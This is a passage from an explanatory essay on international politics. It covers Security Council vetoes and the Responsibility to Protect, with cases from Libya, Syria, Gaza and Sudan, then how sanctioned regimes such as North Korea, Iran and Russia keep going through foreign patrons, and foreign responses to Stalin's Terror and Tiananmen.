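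## Why does the UN Security Council so seldom act?

The UN Security Council authorised neither NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999 nor the American and Israeli attack on Iran in 2026. Under the UN Charter, a state may use force against another only in self-defence or with the Council's approval. The Council can also order sanctions that every UN member must apply. For a ruler who lives on foreign money and arms, such an order could be very dangerous, because it would also bind the states that replace what others withdraw. When Western governments impose sanctions without the Council, those states remain free to trade with him.

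### How one vote can stop the Council

The Council has 15 members. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members, and the General Assembly, where all 193 UN members have a vote, elects the other ten. To use its strongest powers, the Council must first find a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then impose sanctions under Article 41 of the Charter or authorise force under Article 42. It has no army of its own, so it relies on governments to volunteer their forces.

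A resolution of this kind needs nine votes in favour and no vote against from a permanent member, though permanent members can abstain without blocking it. A permanent member's vote against a draft counts as a veto only if the draft got the nine votes it needed, according to the UK government's *Vetoed draft resolutions in the UN Security Council* (2015).

The great powers insisted on the veto when they founded the UN in 1945. They would not let other states commit them to a war they opposed, and the UN's predecessor, the League of Nations, had suffered from the absence of the United States. When smaller countries objected, the American senator Tom Connally told them they could defeat the veto only by tearing up the Charter, then tore up his own copy, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026).

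The table gives the totals on 7 April 2026, from *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026).

| Permanent member | Vetoes since 1946 | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, then Russia | 156 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 |

These totals leave out the "pocket veto", in which governments drop or weaken a draft because they expect a permanent member to block it. Security Council Report says the threat of a veto helped prevent meaningful action over atrocities in Rwanda, Sri Lanka and Sudan.

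The more governments the permanent members want to protect, the less often the Council can act. Suppose each of the five had a 20 per cent chance of wanting to protect a particular government, independently of the others. The chance that none of them would is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If they instead acted as two independent blocs, each with a 20 per cent chance, the figure would be 0.8², or 64 per cent. The real Council is between these two cases. China cast all 15 of its vetoes between 2007 and 2025 together with Russia, but it often abstained when Russia vetoed alone.

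The Council can fail to act even when no member uses its veto. In April 1994, two weeks into the Rwandan genocide, it voted unanimously to withdraw most of its peacekeepers. Ten Belgian soldiers had been murdered, and few governments were willing to send replacements.

### The Responsibility to Protect

After the UN failed to act in Rwanda and NATO acted without it in Kosovo, Canada set up an international commission in September 2000 to look for a solution. Its report of December 2001 argued that sovereignty gives a government a responsibility to protect its people, and that other states take on this responsibility when the government cannot or will not meet it. The commission would have allowed military intervention only against large-scale killing or ethnic cleansing, as a last resort, with proportionate means and a reasonable chance of success. It also asked permanent members not to veto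 such interventions unless their "vital state interests" were at stake, but a member protecting a client state could always claim that they were.

World leaders adopted a narrower version in 2005 as the Responsibility to Protect. The text appears in the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *2005 World Summit Outcome A/60/L.1* (2005). Paragraph 138 says each state must protect its populations from genocide, war crimes, ethnic cleansing and crimes against humanity. Under paragraph 139, other states should help by peaceful means. If peaceful means are inadequate and a government is "manifestly failing" to protect its people, other states are "prepared to take collective action" through the Security Council, case by case.

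The UN secretary-general's 2009 report, the United Nations' *Implementing the responsibility to protect*, divided these commitments into three pillars:

- Each state protects its own population.
- Other states help it to do so.
- Other states respond in time and decisively if it fails, using force only with the Council's authority.

None of this created a new legal duty to intervene. The summit document is a political commitment, and the leaders deliberately left the Council free to do nothing by using the words "prepared to" and "case by case". During the negotiations, the American ambassador, John Bolton, wrote that the United States would not accept an obligation to intervene. The leaders also left out the commission's tests for using force and, reportedly under pressure from China, Russia and the United States, its request for restraint on the veto.

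States already had one relevant duty, under the Genocide Convention of 1948. In 2007 the International Court of Justice ruled that a government with influence over people likely to commit genocide abroad must use that influence to try to stop them. But the government must stay within international law, so the convention does not permit it to invade.

### Libya in 2011

In February 2011 Libyans rose up against Muammar Gaddafi, and his forces shot protesters. The uprising soon became a civil war. On 26 February the Council voted unanimously to impose an arms embargo and other sanctions and to refer Libya to the International Criminal Court. By mid-March Gaddafi's troops were nearing Benghazi, the rebels' main city. On 17 March he threatened to show no mercy to those who resisted, but promised to spare anyone who gave up their weapons.

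On 17 March 2011 the Council passed Resolution 1973 on Libya by ten votes to none, with Brazil, China, Germany, India and Russia abstaining. The resolution created a no-fly zone and authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, but ruled out a foreign occupation force. The Arab League had asked for a no-fly zone, which made a veto harder to justify.

French aircraft struck Gaddafi's forces outside Benghazi two days later, and the city did not fall. But the bombing went on for seven months. In April the leaders of the United States, Britain and France wrote that the resolution did not authorise them to remove Gaddafi by force, but that NATO must continue its operations while he remained in power. France and Qatar armed the rebels. Gaddafi accepted an African Union ceasefire plan, though his forces kept fighting, and the rebels rejected it because it left him in power. In October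 NATO aircraft hit his convoy as he fled Sirte, and rebels captured and killed him. Supporters of the campaign argued that civilians could not be safe while he ruled.

How many lives the intervention saved depends on what would have happened in Benghazi without it. President Barack Obama warned of a massacre in a city of nearly 700,000 people. Kuperman, whose argument about moral hazard appeared earlier, estimated that about 1,000 people had died when NATO intervened, that Gaddafi was about to win, and that the longer war killed at least 7,000 more. By those figures, the intervention saved lives on balance only if Gaddafi's victory would have led to more than 7,000 further deaths, about 1 per cent of Benghazi's population.

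Kuperman doubts that this would have happened, because Gaddafi's troops had not massacred civilians in the towns they had retaken. In Misrata, women and children made up only about 3 per cent of the 949 people wounded in the first weeks of fighting. This suggests the troops were not firing at everyone, but it is weaker evidence of what they would have done to captured men. At Srebrenica, the victims were nearly all men and boys. A British parliamentary committee concluded in 2016 that the threat to civilians had been overstated and that a limited intervention had drifted into regime change.

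The bombing itself killed relatively few civilians. A UN inquiry confirmed 60 deaths in the strikes it investigated. But Libya fell into another civil war in 2014. When the Council renewed the UN mission there in October 2026, the mission's tasks still included reuniting the country's institutions, according to UA.News' *Russia blocks US resolution on Western Sahara*.

### Eighteen vetoes on Syria

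Syria's government began shooting protesters in March 2011. Between then and 2023, Russia vetoed 18 draft resolutions on the war that followed, and China joined it on 10 of them.

| Date | Vetoed by | What the draft would have done |
|---|---|---|
| 4 October 2011 | Russia, China | Condemned the crackdown and raised the possibility of sanctions |
| 4 February 2012 | Russia, China | Backed an Arab League plan for President Assad to hand power to his deputy |
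| 19 July 2012 | Russia, China | Threatened sanctions unless the army withdrew heavy weapons from towns |
| 22 May 2014 | Russia, China | Referred Syria to the International Criminal Court |
| 8 October 2016 | Russia | Demanded an end to the bombing of Aleppo |
| 5 December 2016 | Russia, China | Demanded a seven-day truce in Aleppo |
| 28 February 2017 | Russia, China | Imposed sanctions over chemical weapons |
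| 12 April 2017 | Russia | Condemned a chemical attack and demanded cooperation with investigators |
| 24 October, 16 and 17 November 2017 | Russia | Extended the inquiry into who had used chemical weapons (three drafts) |
| 10 April 2018 | Russia | Created a new inquiry of this kind |
| 19 September 2019 | Russia, China | Demanded a ceasefire in Idlib |
| 20 December 2019, 7 and 10 July 2020 | Russia, China | Extended aid deliveries across Syria's borders (three drafts) |
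| 8 July 2022 and 11 July 2023 | Russia | Extended aid deliveries across the Turkish border (two drafts) |

None of these drafts would have authorised an invasion or air strikes, and only the February 2017 draft would have imposed sanctions immediately. Russian aircraft had been bombing rebel areas since September 2015, so the vetoes over Aleppo also protected Russian operations.

The Council did agree on some measures. In 2013 it ordered the removal of Syria's declared chemical weapons, under a deal Russia had helped negotiate, and in 2014 it allowed aid to cross the border without the government's consent. This permission had to be renewed, which let Russia narrow it and then end it.

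Russian protection kept Assad in power only until December 2024, when rebels took Damascus after an offensive of less than two weeks, while Russia was occupied with its war in Ukraine. Assad fled to Moscow.

### Did Libya cause the deadlock over Syria?

When Russia cast its first veto on Syria, its ambassador, Vitaly Churkin, said the Council could not consider Syria separately from what had happened in Libya. Other governments shared the complaint. Brazil, India and South Africa abstained on the same draft, and South Africa had voted for Resolution 1973 seven months before.

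Russia's earlier behaviour weakens this explanation. Before the Libya intervention, Russia and China had vetoed a draft resolution criticising Myanmar's military rulers in 2007 and one imposing sanctions on Zimbabwe's leaders in 2008. Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, compared Resolution 1973 to a medieval call for a crusade two days into the bombing, well before NATO's aims had clearly changed. President Dmitry Medvedev, who had let Russia abstain on the resolution, rebuked him, but Putin returned to the presidency in 2012.

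The second draft on Syria is a better test. It stated that it did not authorise force, which should have satisfied a government worried mainly about another Libya. India and South Africa voted for it. Russia, which sold Assad arms and had a naval facility at Tartus, vetoed it with China. Russia may still have feared that a demand for Assad to step aside would lead to intervention later, despite this wording. But that fear does not easily explain why Russia later blocked aid convoys and chemical weapons inquiries.

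The intervention in Libya probably made the early vetoes on Syria easier to defend and lost the Western drafts some support in 2011. It may also explain more of China's behaviour than Russia's, because China had much less at stake in Syria. Russian interests better explain why the deadlock lasted 12 years.

### Clients of other permanent members

Western governments have also shielded their partners. Between 1974 and 1981 Britain, France and the United States jointly vetoed ten draft resolutions on South Africa and its occupation of Namibia. All three had strong economic ties with South Africa and argued that harsher measures would be counterproductive, but they accepted a mandatory arms embargo in 1977.

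Since 1970 the United States has used its veto most often to protect Israel. During the war in Gaza, which followed the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it vetoed six drafts, on 18 October and 8 December 2023, 20 February and 20 November 2024, and 4 June and 18 September 2025. The first called for humanitarian pauses and the other five for a ceasefire. The Dag Hammarskjöld Library's *Security Council*, the UN's official list, includes the last two vetoes. All 14 other members supported each of the last three drafts. American diplomats objected that the texts did not properly condemn Hamas, or did not make a ceasefire depend on the release of hostages. By the time of the last veto the war had killed more than 65,000 Palestinians, according to Gaza's health ministry, which does not separate fighters from civilians.

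Israel's leaders did not need the votes or taxes of the people in Gaza, and the American veto blocked one source of outside pressure. Russia and China also vetoed American draft resolutions on the war.

On 18 November 2024, Russia vetoed a draft resolution on Sudan written by Britain and Sierra Leone, although China and the other 13 members voted for it. The draft called on the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces to stop fighting and protect civilians, and asked the UN to propose a way of monitoring whether they kept their promises. Russia said the draft failed to respect Sudan's sovereignty and its government's responsibility for protecting civilians. Russia had earlier worked with the paramilitaries through the Wagner mercenary group, but by then it was courting the army, from which it wanted a naval base on the Red Sea. Even if the draft had passed, it might not have saved El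 Fasher eleven months later, because it offered no troops.

### Ways around the veto

Governments can abolish the veto only if all five permanent members ratify the change to the Charter. Most reformers therefore try to make vetoes more embarrassing or find another body to act.

General Assembly Resolution 76/262, which Liechtenstein proposed and the Assembly adopted in April 2022, requires the Assembly to debate every veto within ten working days unless it is already discussing the matter in an emergency session. By early November 2026 the Assembly had held 15 such debates, according to allAfrica's *L'Assemblée générale se réunit mardi pour discuter du recours au veto*. The debates cannot overturn a veto, as The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto* notes.

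The rule that the General Assembly must meet to discuss each veto has had no visible deterrent effect. Permanent members blocked seven drafts in 2024, the most since 1986, though they might have blocked more without the rule. In July 2022 the Council agreed to extend aid to Syria days after a Russian veto, but before the Assembly had met to discuss that veto.

The General Assembly can also recommend action. Under a 1950 procedure called Uniting for Peace, nine Council members can refer a deadlocked crisis to it, and no permanent member can veto the referral. But its recommendations are not binding, and it has used the procedure to recommend force only once, in Korea in 1951. In 2016, without using this procedure, the Assembly created a body to collect evidence of crimes in Syria for future trials. It did not need Russia's consent to do so.

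In 2015, France and Mexico proposed a voluntary pledge by permanent members not to use the veto in cases of mass atrocity. A separate voluntary code of conduct from the same year asks all states not to vote against credible draft resolutions to prevent or end such crimes. Security Council Report counts 107 supporters for the pledge and 130 for the code. But France and Britain are the only permanent members to back the code. China, Russia and the United States, which have cast every veto since 1989, support neither.

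Article 27(3) of the Charter already requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully. Members often obeyed this rule in the UN's first years but have largely ignored it since. The rule does not cover votes on sanctions or force, so obeying it would not have prevented most of the vetoes that matter to a ruler who fears coercion.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran was designed to reverse the effect of the veto. If a party complained that Iran had broken the deal, UN sanctions would return automatically unless the Council voted to keep them suspended, so a veto could only help to restore them. Britain, France and Germany triggered this process in August 2025. Russia and China called the move invalid and said the sanctions had expired for good that October. In September 2026 they vetoed a draft to keep a panel of experts monitoring the sanctions, and by then disagreement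 over appointments had left the Council's Iran committee without a chair and unable to work (The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran* (2026)). Western governments consider the sanctions restored, but the rule could not make Iran's partners enforce them.

Regional organisations can mediate and suspend members on their own, but the UN Charter requires the Council's approval before they use force. The African Union's founding treaty gives it a right to intervene against genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity. In December 2015 its own Peace and Security Council approved 5,000 troops for Burundi, where the government was killing opponents. President Pierre Nkurunziza threatened to fight them, and the next month African leaders decided not to send them without his consent. West African troops entered the Gambia in January 2017, after President Yahya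 Jammeh refused to accept an election defeat, and he left within days. Jammeh was easier to remove than most rulers because the new president had invited the troops, and the Gambia had a tiny army and was almost surrounded by Senegal, which led the force.

### Does the doctrine prevent killing more quietly?

Defenders of the Responsibility to Protect say the Council's public failures hide its successes. Their best-known case is Kenya, where more than 1,000 people died in ethnic violence after the disputed election of December 2007. An African Union team led by former UN secretary-general Kofi Annan persuaded the rival leaders to share power after about six weeks of talks, and most of the violence stopped. The settlement did not require an invasion, and no permanent member had reason to object to it.

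The doctrine may have helped diplomats treat the violence as their business early on. But Annan's team also had the backing of the United States and other donors, and Kenya's leaders had an economy to save. African mediators had also settled conflicts before 2005, so it is hard to say what the doctrine added.

Some governments, especially since the intervention in Libya, object that the responsibility to protect lets powerful countries overthrow their enemies. Other critics, including the political scientist Aidan Hehir, argue that governments support the doctrine because it requires so little of them. The Council's record fits the second criticism better, since Libya is the only case in which it clearly authorised force against a functioning government, without that government's consent, to protect civilians.

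Even the United States, which was willing to use force against Iran, relied little on the doctrine of the responsibility to protect. Thousands of protesters had died in January 2026, but it justified its attack mainly as self-defence (The Jakarta Post's *The responsibility to protect and the war against Iran* (2026)). In October the president of the General Assembly, Khalilur Rahman, told members debating the veto on the Iran panel that their meetings "cannot substitute" for effective action by the Council (Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026)).

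Most governments still endorse the Responsibility to Protect in principle. The General Assembly debated it again in July 2026, when Secretary-General António Guterres warned that responses to atrocities often come "too little, too late", according to WAM's *Guterres urges stronger action on 'Responsibility to Protect' amid rising global conflicts* (2026). He asked governments to appoint officials responsible for preventing atrocities and to invest in mediation and early warning. These measures do not need the Council's approval, but they depend on a government that wants help or can still be persuaded.

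## How do heavily sanctioned regimes keep going?

China and Russia voted for every round of UN sanctions on North Korea between 2006 and 2017. The sanctions remain in force, but North Korea's economy was larger in 2025 than in 2017. The governments of Iran and Russia have also survived years of Western sanctions. All three governments rely on alternative patrons, states that replace the trade, money, arms or diplomatic cover that others withdraw. Relying on patrons is different from self-sufficiency, the ability to sustain an economy and armed forces without imports that others could cut off.

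### North Korea's two patrons

South Korea's central bank estimates the North's economy because the North publishes few figures. The Korea Times' *N. Korean economy grows over 3% for 3rd consecutive year in 2025* (2026) reported the bank's latest growth estimates of 3.1 per cent for 2023, 3.7 per cent for 2024 and 3.5 per cent for 2025. The country is still very poor, with a national income of about $34 billion, less than 2 per cent of South Korea's.

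Most of North Korea's imports come from China. Trade between the two countries reached $2.53 billion in the first ten months of 2026, compared with $2.74 billion in all of 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Busy bridge traffic shows importance of Chinese trade to North Korea* (2026). Nearly $2 billion of the 2026 total was Chinese exports, so North Korea officially bought almost four times as much as it sold. Many of its legal exports are modest goods such as wigs, which North Koreans make from imported Chinese hair. It has to cover the gap with money that Chinese customs data do not show, including payments from Russia, the wages of workers abroad and stolen cryptocurrency.

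North Korea began shipping arms to Russia for the war in Ukraine in 2023. Estimates of the quantity vary widely. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team's *Unlawful Military Cooperation including Arms Transfers between North Korea and Russia* (2025) cites one government's figure of up to 9 million rounds of artillery and rocket ammunition in 2024. The Open Source Centre, a British non-profit, estimated in March 2026 that Russian ships had carried 8 to 11 million rounds since mid-2023, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). North Korea also sent at least 100 ballistic missiles in 2024. A South Korean research institute counted 21,000 North Korean personnel deployed to Russia by the end of 2025.

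In return, Russia has supplied fuel, air defences, jamming equipment and data that helped North Korea make its missiles more accurate. UN sanctions limit North Korea to 500,000 barrels of refined oil a year, but the monitoring team cites an analysis of tanker visits suggesting that Russia alone supplied more than a million barrels between March and October 2024. The arms trade has also helped North Korean factories. Output in heavy and chemical industry rose by 10.7 per cent in 2024, the fastest rate since South Korea's central bank began its estimates in 1991 (Korea Economic Institute's *What to Make of North Korea’s Fastest Economic Growth Since 2016*).

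A UN panel of experts had monitored the sanctions since 2009 and published 20 reports. It had begun investigating the arms shipments when Russia vetoed the renewal of its mandate in March 2024, and the panel closed at the end of April. Russia thus used its veto to protect its own arms purchases. Eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the monitoring team that October to continue the work. But the team is not a UN body, and Security Council Report notes that some Council members seem to give it less authority than the old panel.

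### Selling oil under sanctions

Russia and Iran have far more to sell than North Korea, so their main problem is getting oil to customers and collecting the money. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the European Union banned most seaborne imports of Russian oil. The G7 countries and the EU also forbade their shipping and insurance companies to carry or insure Russian oil for other customers unless it sold below a set price.

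To sell above that price, Russia needs a buyer outside the sanctions, usually in China or India, who can demand a discount because fewer buyers are competing for the oil. It also needs a tanker that does not depend on Western companies. Traders have assembled a "shadow fleet" of such tankers, which The Moscow Times (2026) describes as often under-insured and sailing under obscure flags. Some of these ships turn off their tracking equipment or transfer oil to another ship at sea, which makes the oil's origin harder to trace. The buyer can pay in yuan or another currency through banks that do little business with the West.

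A discount matters less when the world price is high:

**income per barrel = world price − discount − extra cost of shipping**

If the world price is $70, the discount $15 and the extra shipping cost $5, the seller keeps $50. If the price rises to $110 and the discount to $20, the seller keeps $85, despite giving the buyer a larger discount.

Something like this happened in 2026, when the war with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which the Gulf states export most of their oil. The law firm Steptoe (2026) put the market price of Russian crude at about €90 a barrel in March and the value of the shadow fleet's cargo at €305 million a day. According to Kommersant's *Нефтегазовые доходы бюджета в ноябре резко выросли* (2026), the price Russia uses to calculate oil taxes averaged $101.50 in October, nearly twice the $53.70 of a year earlier, though it fell to about $71 in November.

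On 23 April the EU adopted its twentieth package of sanctions against Russia, which added 46 ships to its list of the shadow fleet, for a total of 632. Listed ships may not enter EU ports or receive services from EU companies (European Commission, 2026). The EU also removed 11 ships from the list, which gives owners some reason to stop carrying Russian oil. The package prepares for a complete ban on maritime services for Russian oil if the G7 agrees. Steptoe warns that such a ban could even raise Russia's income once Russia found enough other tankers, because oil on those ships sells above the price cap.

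High prices did not prevent Russia's oil and gas revenue from falling in 2026. The Insider's *Russia’s oil and gas revenues fall 17% in 2026* (2026) attributes the fall from January to September to Ukrainian attacks on oil facilities and to a stronger rouble, which meant each dollar of oil brought in fewer roubles. By the end of November the shortfall had narrowed to 10 per cent, and Kommersant blames low prices in the two months before the war with Iran. Both explanations may be right. Drones can stop a shipment from leaving port, whereas sanctions usually only make delivery more expensive.

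The American naval blockade of Iran shows this difference more clearly. Iran had sold 90 per cent of its exported oil to China, using intermediaries and transfers between ships to evade sanctions. The United States began stopping Iranian tankers in April 2026, relaxed the blockade during a ceasefire and restored it in July. Iran had about 135 million barrels stored on tankers abroad when the war began. It kept selling this oil, but none was left by mid-October, according to shipping data in World Israel News' *Iran loses major revenue stream as overseas oil stockpile runs out* (2026). *Iran Is Being Forced to Do the Unthinkable* (Carlin, 2026) reported in late November that Iran's oil production was about half its pre-war level and its exports by sea were close to zero.

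China had been willing to break American sanctions to buy Iranian oil, but it did not send its navy to keep the oil coming. Chinese refiners, who needed Iran much less than Iran needed them, bought more from other countries instead.

### Front companies and stolen cryptocurrency

Sanctioned governments often import restricted goods through front companies. A trader registers a company in a country that has not joined the sanctions, orders machine tools or electronics, and names a local firm as the customer. When the goods arrive, he sends them on to the sanctioned country. If investigators discover the company, he can register another, often before they have finished investigating the first.

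Blacklisting companies one at a time is slow, so the EU's April package barred all exports of certain machine tools and telecommunications equipment to Kyrgyzstan. The ban covers some items used in drones (OSW, *20th sanctions package*, 2026). Iran uses similar routes. On 21 April the United States sanctioned 14 people, companies and aircraft in Iran, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates for allegedly obtaining or moving weapons and parts for the Iranian government.

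North Korea also steals on a large scale. Its hackers took about $1.2 billion in cryptocurrency in 2024, according to Dawn's *North Korea using crypto, IT workers to dodge UN sanctions*. The US State Department put the 2025 total at more than $2 billion, including $1.4 billion from one exchange, Bybit (Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026)). The thieves move the coins through many accounts and currencies to hide their origin, then pay brokers to turn them into ordinary money. North Korea has also used cryptocurrency directly to trade raw materials and weapons.

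No bank has to approve transfers of stolen cryptocurrency, so cutting North Korea off from banks does not stop them. The thieves still lose some of the money to brokers' fees, and exchanges can freeze coins that investigators have traced. Even so, the thieves took several times as much in 2025 as North Korea earns in a year from its recorded exports to China. Russia has also helped with ordinary banking, by letting North Korean banks make payments through rouble accounts in South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia.

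### Who bears the cost

Inflation helps rulers pass the cost of sanctions on to the people they need least. When export income falls, the currency usually loses value and imported goods become more expensive. Wages then buy less unless employers raise them. A ruler can raise soldiers' pay or give them food, fuel and housing while leaving teachers and pensioners to cope with higher prices.

In North Korea, hunger and inequality worsened in 2025 while the government put weapons first, according to Human Rights Watch's *World Report 2026; North Korea* (2026). Worsening hunger is compatible with the central bank's growth figures, because making shells for Russia raises national output without putting more food in the shops.

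Russia has relied more on taxes. It raised value-added tax from 20 to 22 per cent in January 2026. According to official figures reported in Denar's *Дефицитот во рускиот буџет продолжува да расте* (2026), revenue from outside the oil and gas sector rose by 19 per cent in the first ten months of the year, while oil and gas revenue fell by 14 per cent. The oil and gas share of the budget's income therefore fell from about a quarter to less than a fifth. This fits Escribà-Folch and Wright's argument that some regimes respond to sanctions by taxing their people more. Relying on these taxes also makes the government more dependent on its people, though they have few safe ways to use that dependence against it.

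The Russian government also cannot pay all of its security forces well. The interior minister, Vladimir Kolokoltsev, told the upper house of parliament that a lack of money was causing a staffing crisis in his ministry, which runs the police. Earlier that year he had said it was short of 212,000 people and blamed low pay, poor housing and heavy workloads.

In Iran the blockade may have reached the forces that put down protests, which the government could not easily do without. Inflation had risen to 70 per cent by the autumn of 2026. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said that the shortage of cash was affecting pay in the regular army and the Revolutionary Guard (The Maritime Executive's *The Blockade on Iran Is Now Hitting Home*). The Guard and its Basij militia had carried out the January massacre. Cooper was running the blockade, so he had a strong interest in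 saying it was working. Some former officials were calling for negotiations, but hardliners wanted more attacks on shipping, and there was no clear sign that unpaid men were refusing orders.

### What these regimes still cannot make

All three countries have replaced some imports with goods of their own. Russia, for example, now builds attack drones based on an Iranian design. But the drones still need imported parts, and so do North Korean missiles. Investigators in Ukraine found recently made foreign components in missiles Russia had fired, including some missiles that North Korea had probably built only months earlier.

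| Country | What it largely makes for itself | What it still needs | Who provides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Shells, rockets, ballistic missiles | Oil, vehicles, consumer goods, electronics, modern air defences | Mostly China; Russia for fuel, medicines and air defences |
| Iran | Missiles, drones, much of its fuel and food | Electronics and other weapons parts, modern aircraft, buyers for its oil | China and Russia; traders in Türkiye and the Emirates |
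| Russia | Most heavy weapons, fuel, grain | Advanced chips, precision machine tools, drone parts, extra shells, buyers for its oil | China, North Korea and India; traders who re-export Western goods |

None of these regimes is self-sufficient. Russia comes closest, because it can feed and heat itself and make most of its weapons, but it still needs foreign electronics to build them and export income to pay for them. North Korea looks the most isolated, but it may be the most dependent on a single government. Joung Eun-lee, a researcher at a South Korean state institute, told The Straits Times that China accounts for 96 to 98 per cent of North Korea's foreign trade.

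These rulers still have foreign money, goods and arms to lose, so F in the earlier formula is far from zero. But p, the chance that anyone will make them lose these for killing their own people, has fallen. Much of the leverage that Western governments gave up has passed to China, which could do great damage to any of the three by stopping its trade with them.

### Whether the new suppliers ask for restraint

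North Korea became more repressive while its patrons were supporting it. A UN Human Rights Office report on the decade after 2014, announced in OHCHR's *DPRK* (2025), found that human rights had not improved and had often worsened. Forced labour had increased, and new technology had helped expand surveillance. The report, which drew on more than 300 interviews with people who had escaped, also found that the government was using the death penalty more, including for sharing foreign films and television (BBC's *North Korea executing more people for sharing foreign films and TV*). In February 2026 the UN's special rapporteur on North Korea, Elizabeth Salmón, also reported no improvement over the previous ten years.

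In public, China and Russia have supported Kim Jong Un's regime rather than urging restraint. Both have blocked Security Council action on North Korea in recent years. Human rights groups say China also sent hundreds of North Koreans back across the border in October 2023, even though they faced punishment for having fled. China or Russia may have urged restraint in private, and nobody can say how Kim would have behaved without their support.

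China has put pressure on North Korea over weapons. In 2017 it supported severe UN sanctions after a series of nuclear and missile tests, and trade between the two countries collapsed. Kim suspended his nuclear and long-range missile tests in 2018 and met President Trump. The sanctions may have contributed, but Kim had also just tested a missile that could probably reach the United States, and he kept his weapons. Unlike North Korea's prison camps, the tests threatened China's own interests, because they gave the United States a reason to strengthen its forces nearby.

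China has since become less willing to apply even that kind of pressure. Oh Gyeong-seob, of the Korea Institute for National Unification, told the Korea JoongAng Daily (*North Korea-China trade reaches post-Covid high as new border bridge opens*) that Beijing was once cautious about trade with North Korea because it wanted to look like a responsible power, but came to value cooperation with the North more as its rivalry with the United States grew.

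Russia's customers have behaved similarly. In 2022 India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, told Vladimir Putin that this was not an era for war, and China's leader, Xi Jinping, spoke against the use of nuclear weapons. Neither leader made oil purchases conditional on how Russia treated its dissidents. There is also no public sign that China threatened to stop buying Iranian oil after the massacre of January 2026.

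A ruler who expects to use violence at home will look for patrons who do not object to it, which rules out most governments that would have demanded better treatment of his people. The patrons he finds also profit from the arrangement. China gets cheap oil because Western governments refuse to buy it, and Russia gets shells from a country that few others will trade with. Both could lose these bargains if they demanded an end to repression.

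Having two patrons also helps Kim resist demands from either. If China objected to his conduct, he could rely more on Russia, although Russia makes few of the consumer goods he buys from China.

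## What happens when a great power does the killing?

China and Russia have protected other governments from outside pressure, and they have also used mass violence or mass detention against their own people. When a great power is the abuser, outsiders have no patron to press instead. The great power can also retaliate by closing its market to them, voting against them or siding with their enemies.

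### Stalin's Great Terror, 1937–38

In July 1937 Joseph Stalin told regional Soviet officials to list enemies "to be shot". An order later that month set a first quota of about 76,000 executions, and panels of three officials sentenced people without a proper trial. Other operations targeted Poles, Germans and other minorities, because Soviet leaders thought hostile foreign powers could recruit them. The biography *Stalin* estimates that the police arrested about 1.6 million people and shot 700,000 of them by November 1938, or roughly 1,500 a day. Official Soviet records list 681,692 executions for 1937 and 1938.

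Foreigners knew that something terrible was happening but not how large it was. The economist Paul Gregory notes that the orders were top secret. Time magazine reported some 1,300 victims, fewer than the police shot on an average day. In October 1937 William McDermott, a newspaper correspondent in Moscow, wrote that no outsider knew how serious the crisis was.

Diplomats saw more, because the police were arresting people around them. Joseph Davies, the American ambassador, called the Terror "a horrifying fact" in a 1938 dispatch, *The Ambassador in the Soviet Union (Davies) to the Secretary of State*. He described families living in fear of early-morning police raids. But he thought the purge was aimed at the Communist Party, when most of those shot were ordinary people. He also largely believed the treason charges at the show trials of former Soviet leaders, though according to *Diplomatic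 Differences* (Welch and Evans, 2023), his embassy's Russian-speaking secretaries did not.

Foreign governments mostly tried to help their own citizens. In late 1937 Loy Henderson, another American diplomat, reported in *The Chargé in the Soviet Union (Henderson) to the Secretary of State* that the police were holding more than 300 Germans and hundreds of Iranians. Nearly every embassy was trying to find out what had happened to its citizens, and Britain was vigorously protesting the arrest of one technician. These efforts sometimes worked. Davies wrote that Soviet officials had let his staff see two arrested Americans before their trials.

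Trade with the Soviet Union continued. A new commercial agreement with the United States came into force on 6 August 1937, the day after the mass executions were due to begin in most regions. The Soviet Union promised to buy at least $40 million of American goods in a year, and the United States granted it unconditional most-favoured-nation status for the first time, according to the Evening Star's *Russia and America* (1937). This status gave Soviet goods the lowest tariffs the United States generally offered. An agreement on similar terms was still in force in 1940.

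The Terror did Stalin almost no harm abroad. France had been his ally since 1935, and his foreign minister, Maxim Litvinov, was seeking a wider alliance against Germany. Joseph Davies, the American ambassador, thought foreign governments were wise to keep their embassies in Moscow because the Soviet Union was becoming so powerful. The League of Nations expelled the Soviet Union in December 1939 for invading Finland, not for the Terror.

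### China after Tiananmen

On the night of 3 June 1989, Chinese troops shot their way through Beijing to clear pro-democracy protesters from Tiananmen Square. The government admitted to a little over 200 civilian deaths, while other estimates range from several hundred to several thousand. Many foreign journalists had come to Beijing for Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev's visit in May, so news of the killings reached the world within hours.

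President George H. W. Bush suspended arms sales to China and contacts with its army on 5 June. Human Rights Watch reported that he acted reluctantly, after pressure from Congress. Two weeks later he barred high-level visits and opposed international loans to China. The table draws mainly on the Los Angeles Times' *Many 1989 U.S. Sanctions on China Eased or Ended* (1991) and the Congressional Research Service's *China* (2016).

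| Measure taken in 1989 | What became of it |
|---|---|
| US ban on high-level visits | Bush secretly sent two senior officials to Beijing in July and December 1989; the ban had little effect by mid-1991 |
| US opposition to World Bank loans | From January 1990 the US accepted loans for basic needs; by mid-1991 it no longer tried to stop larger ones |
| US pressure on Japan to hold up a $5.5 billion loan package | Bush dropped his objection in mid-1990 |
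| US ban on satellite exports | Presidents waived it case by case |
| US suspension of investment insurance and finance | Still in force in 2016 |
| US ban on arms and police equipment | Still in force in 2016 |
| European arms ban | Still in place, but each government decides what it covers |

The loans gave outsiders some influence. China ended martial law in Beijing in January 1990, and that June it let the dissident scientist Fang Lizhi leave the American embassy, where he had taken refuge. Shortly afterwards Bush told Japan that it could decide for itself about lending. But releasing Fang was a small concession for billions of dollars in loans, and China did not allow independent political parties or reconsider its verdict on the protests.

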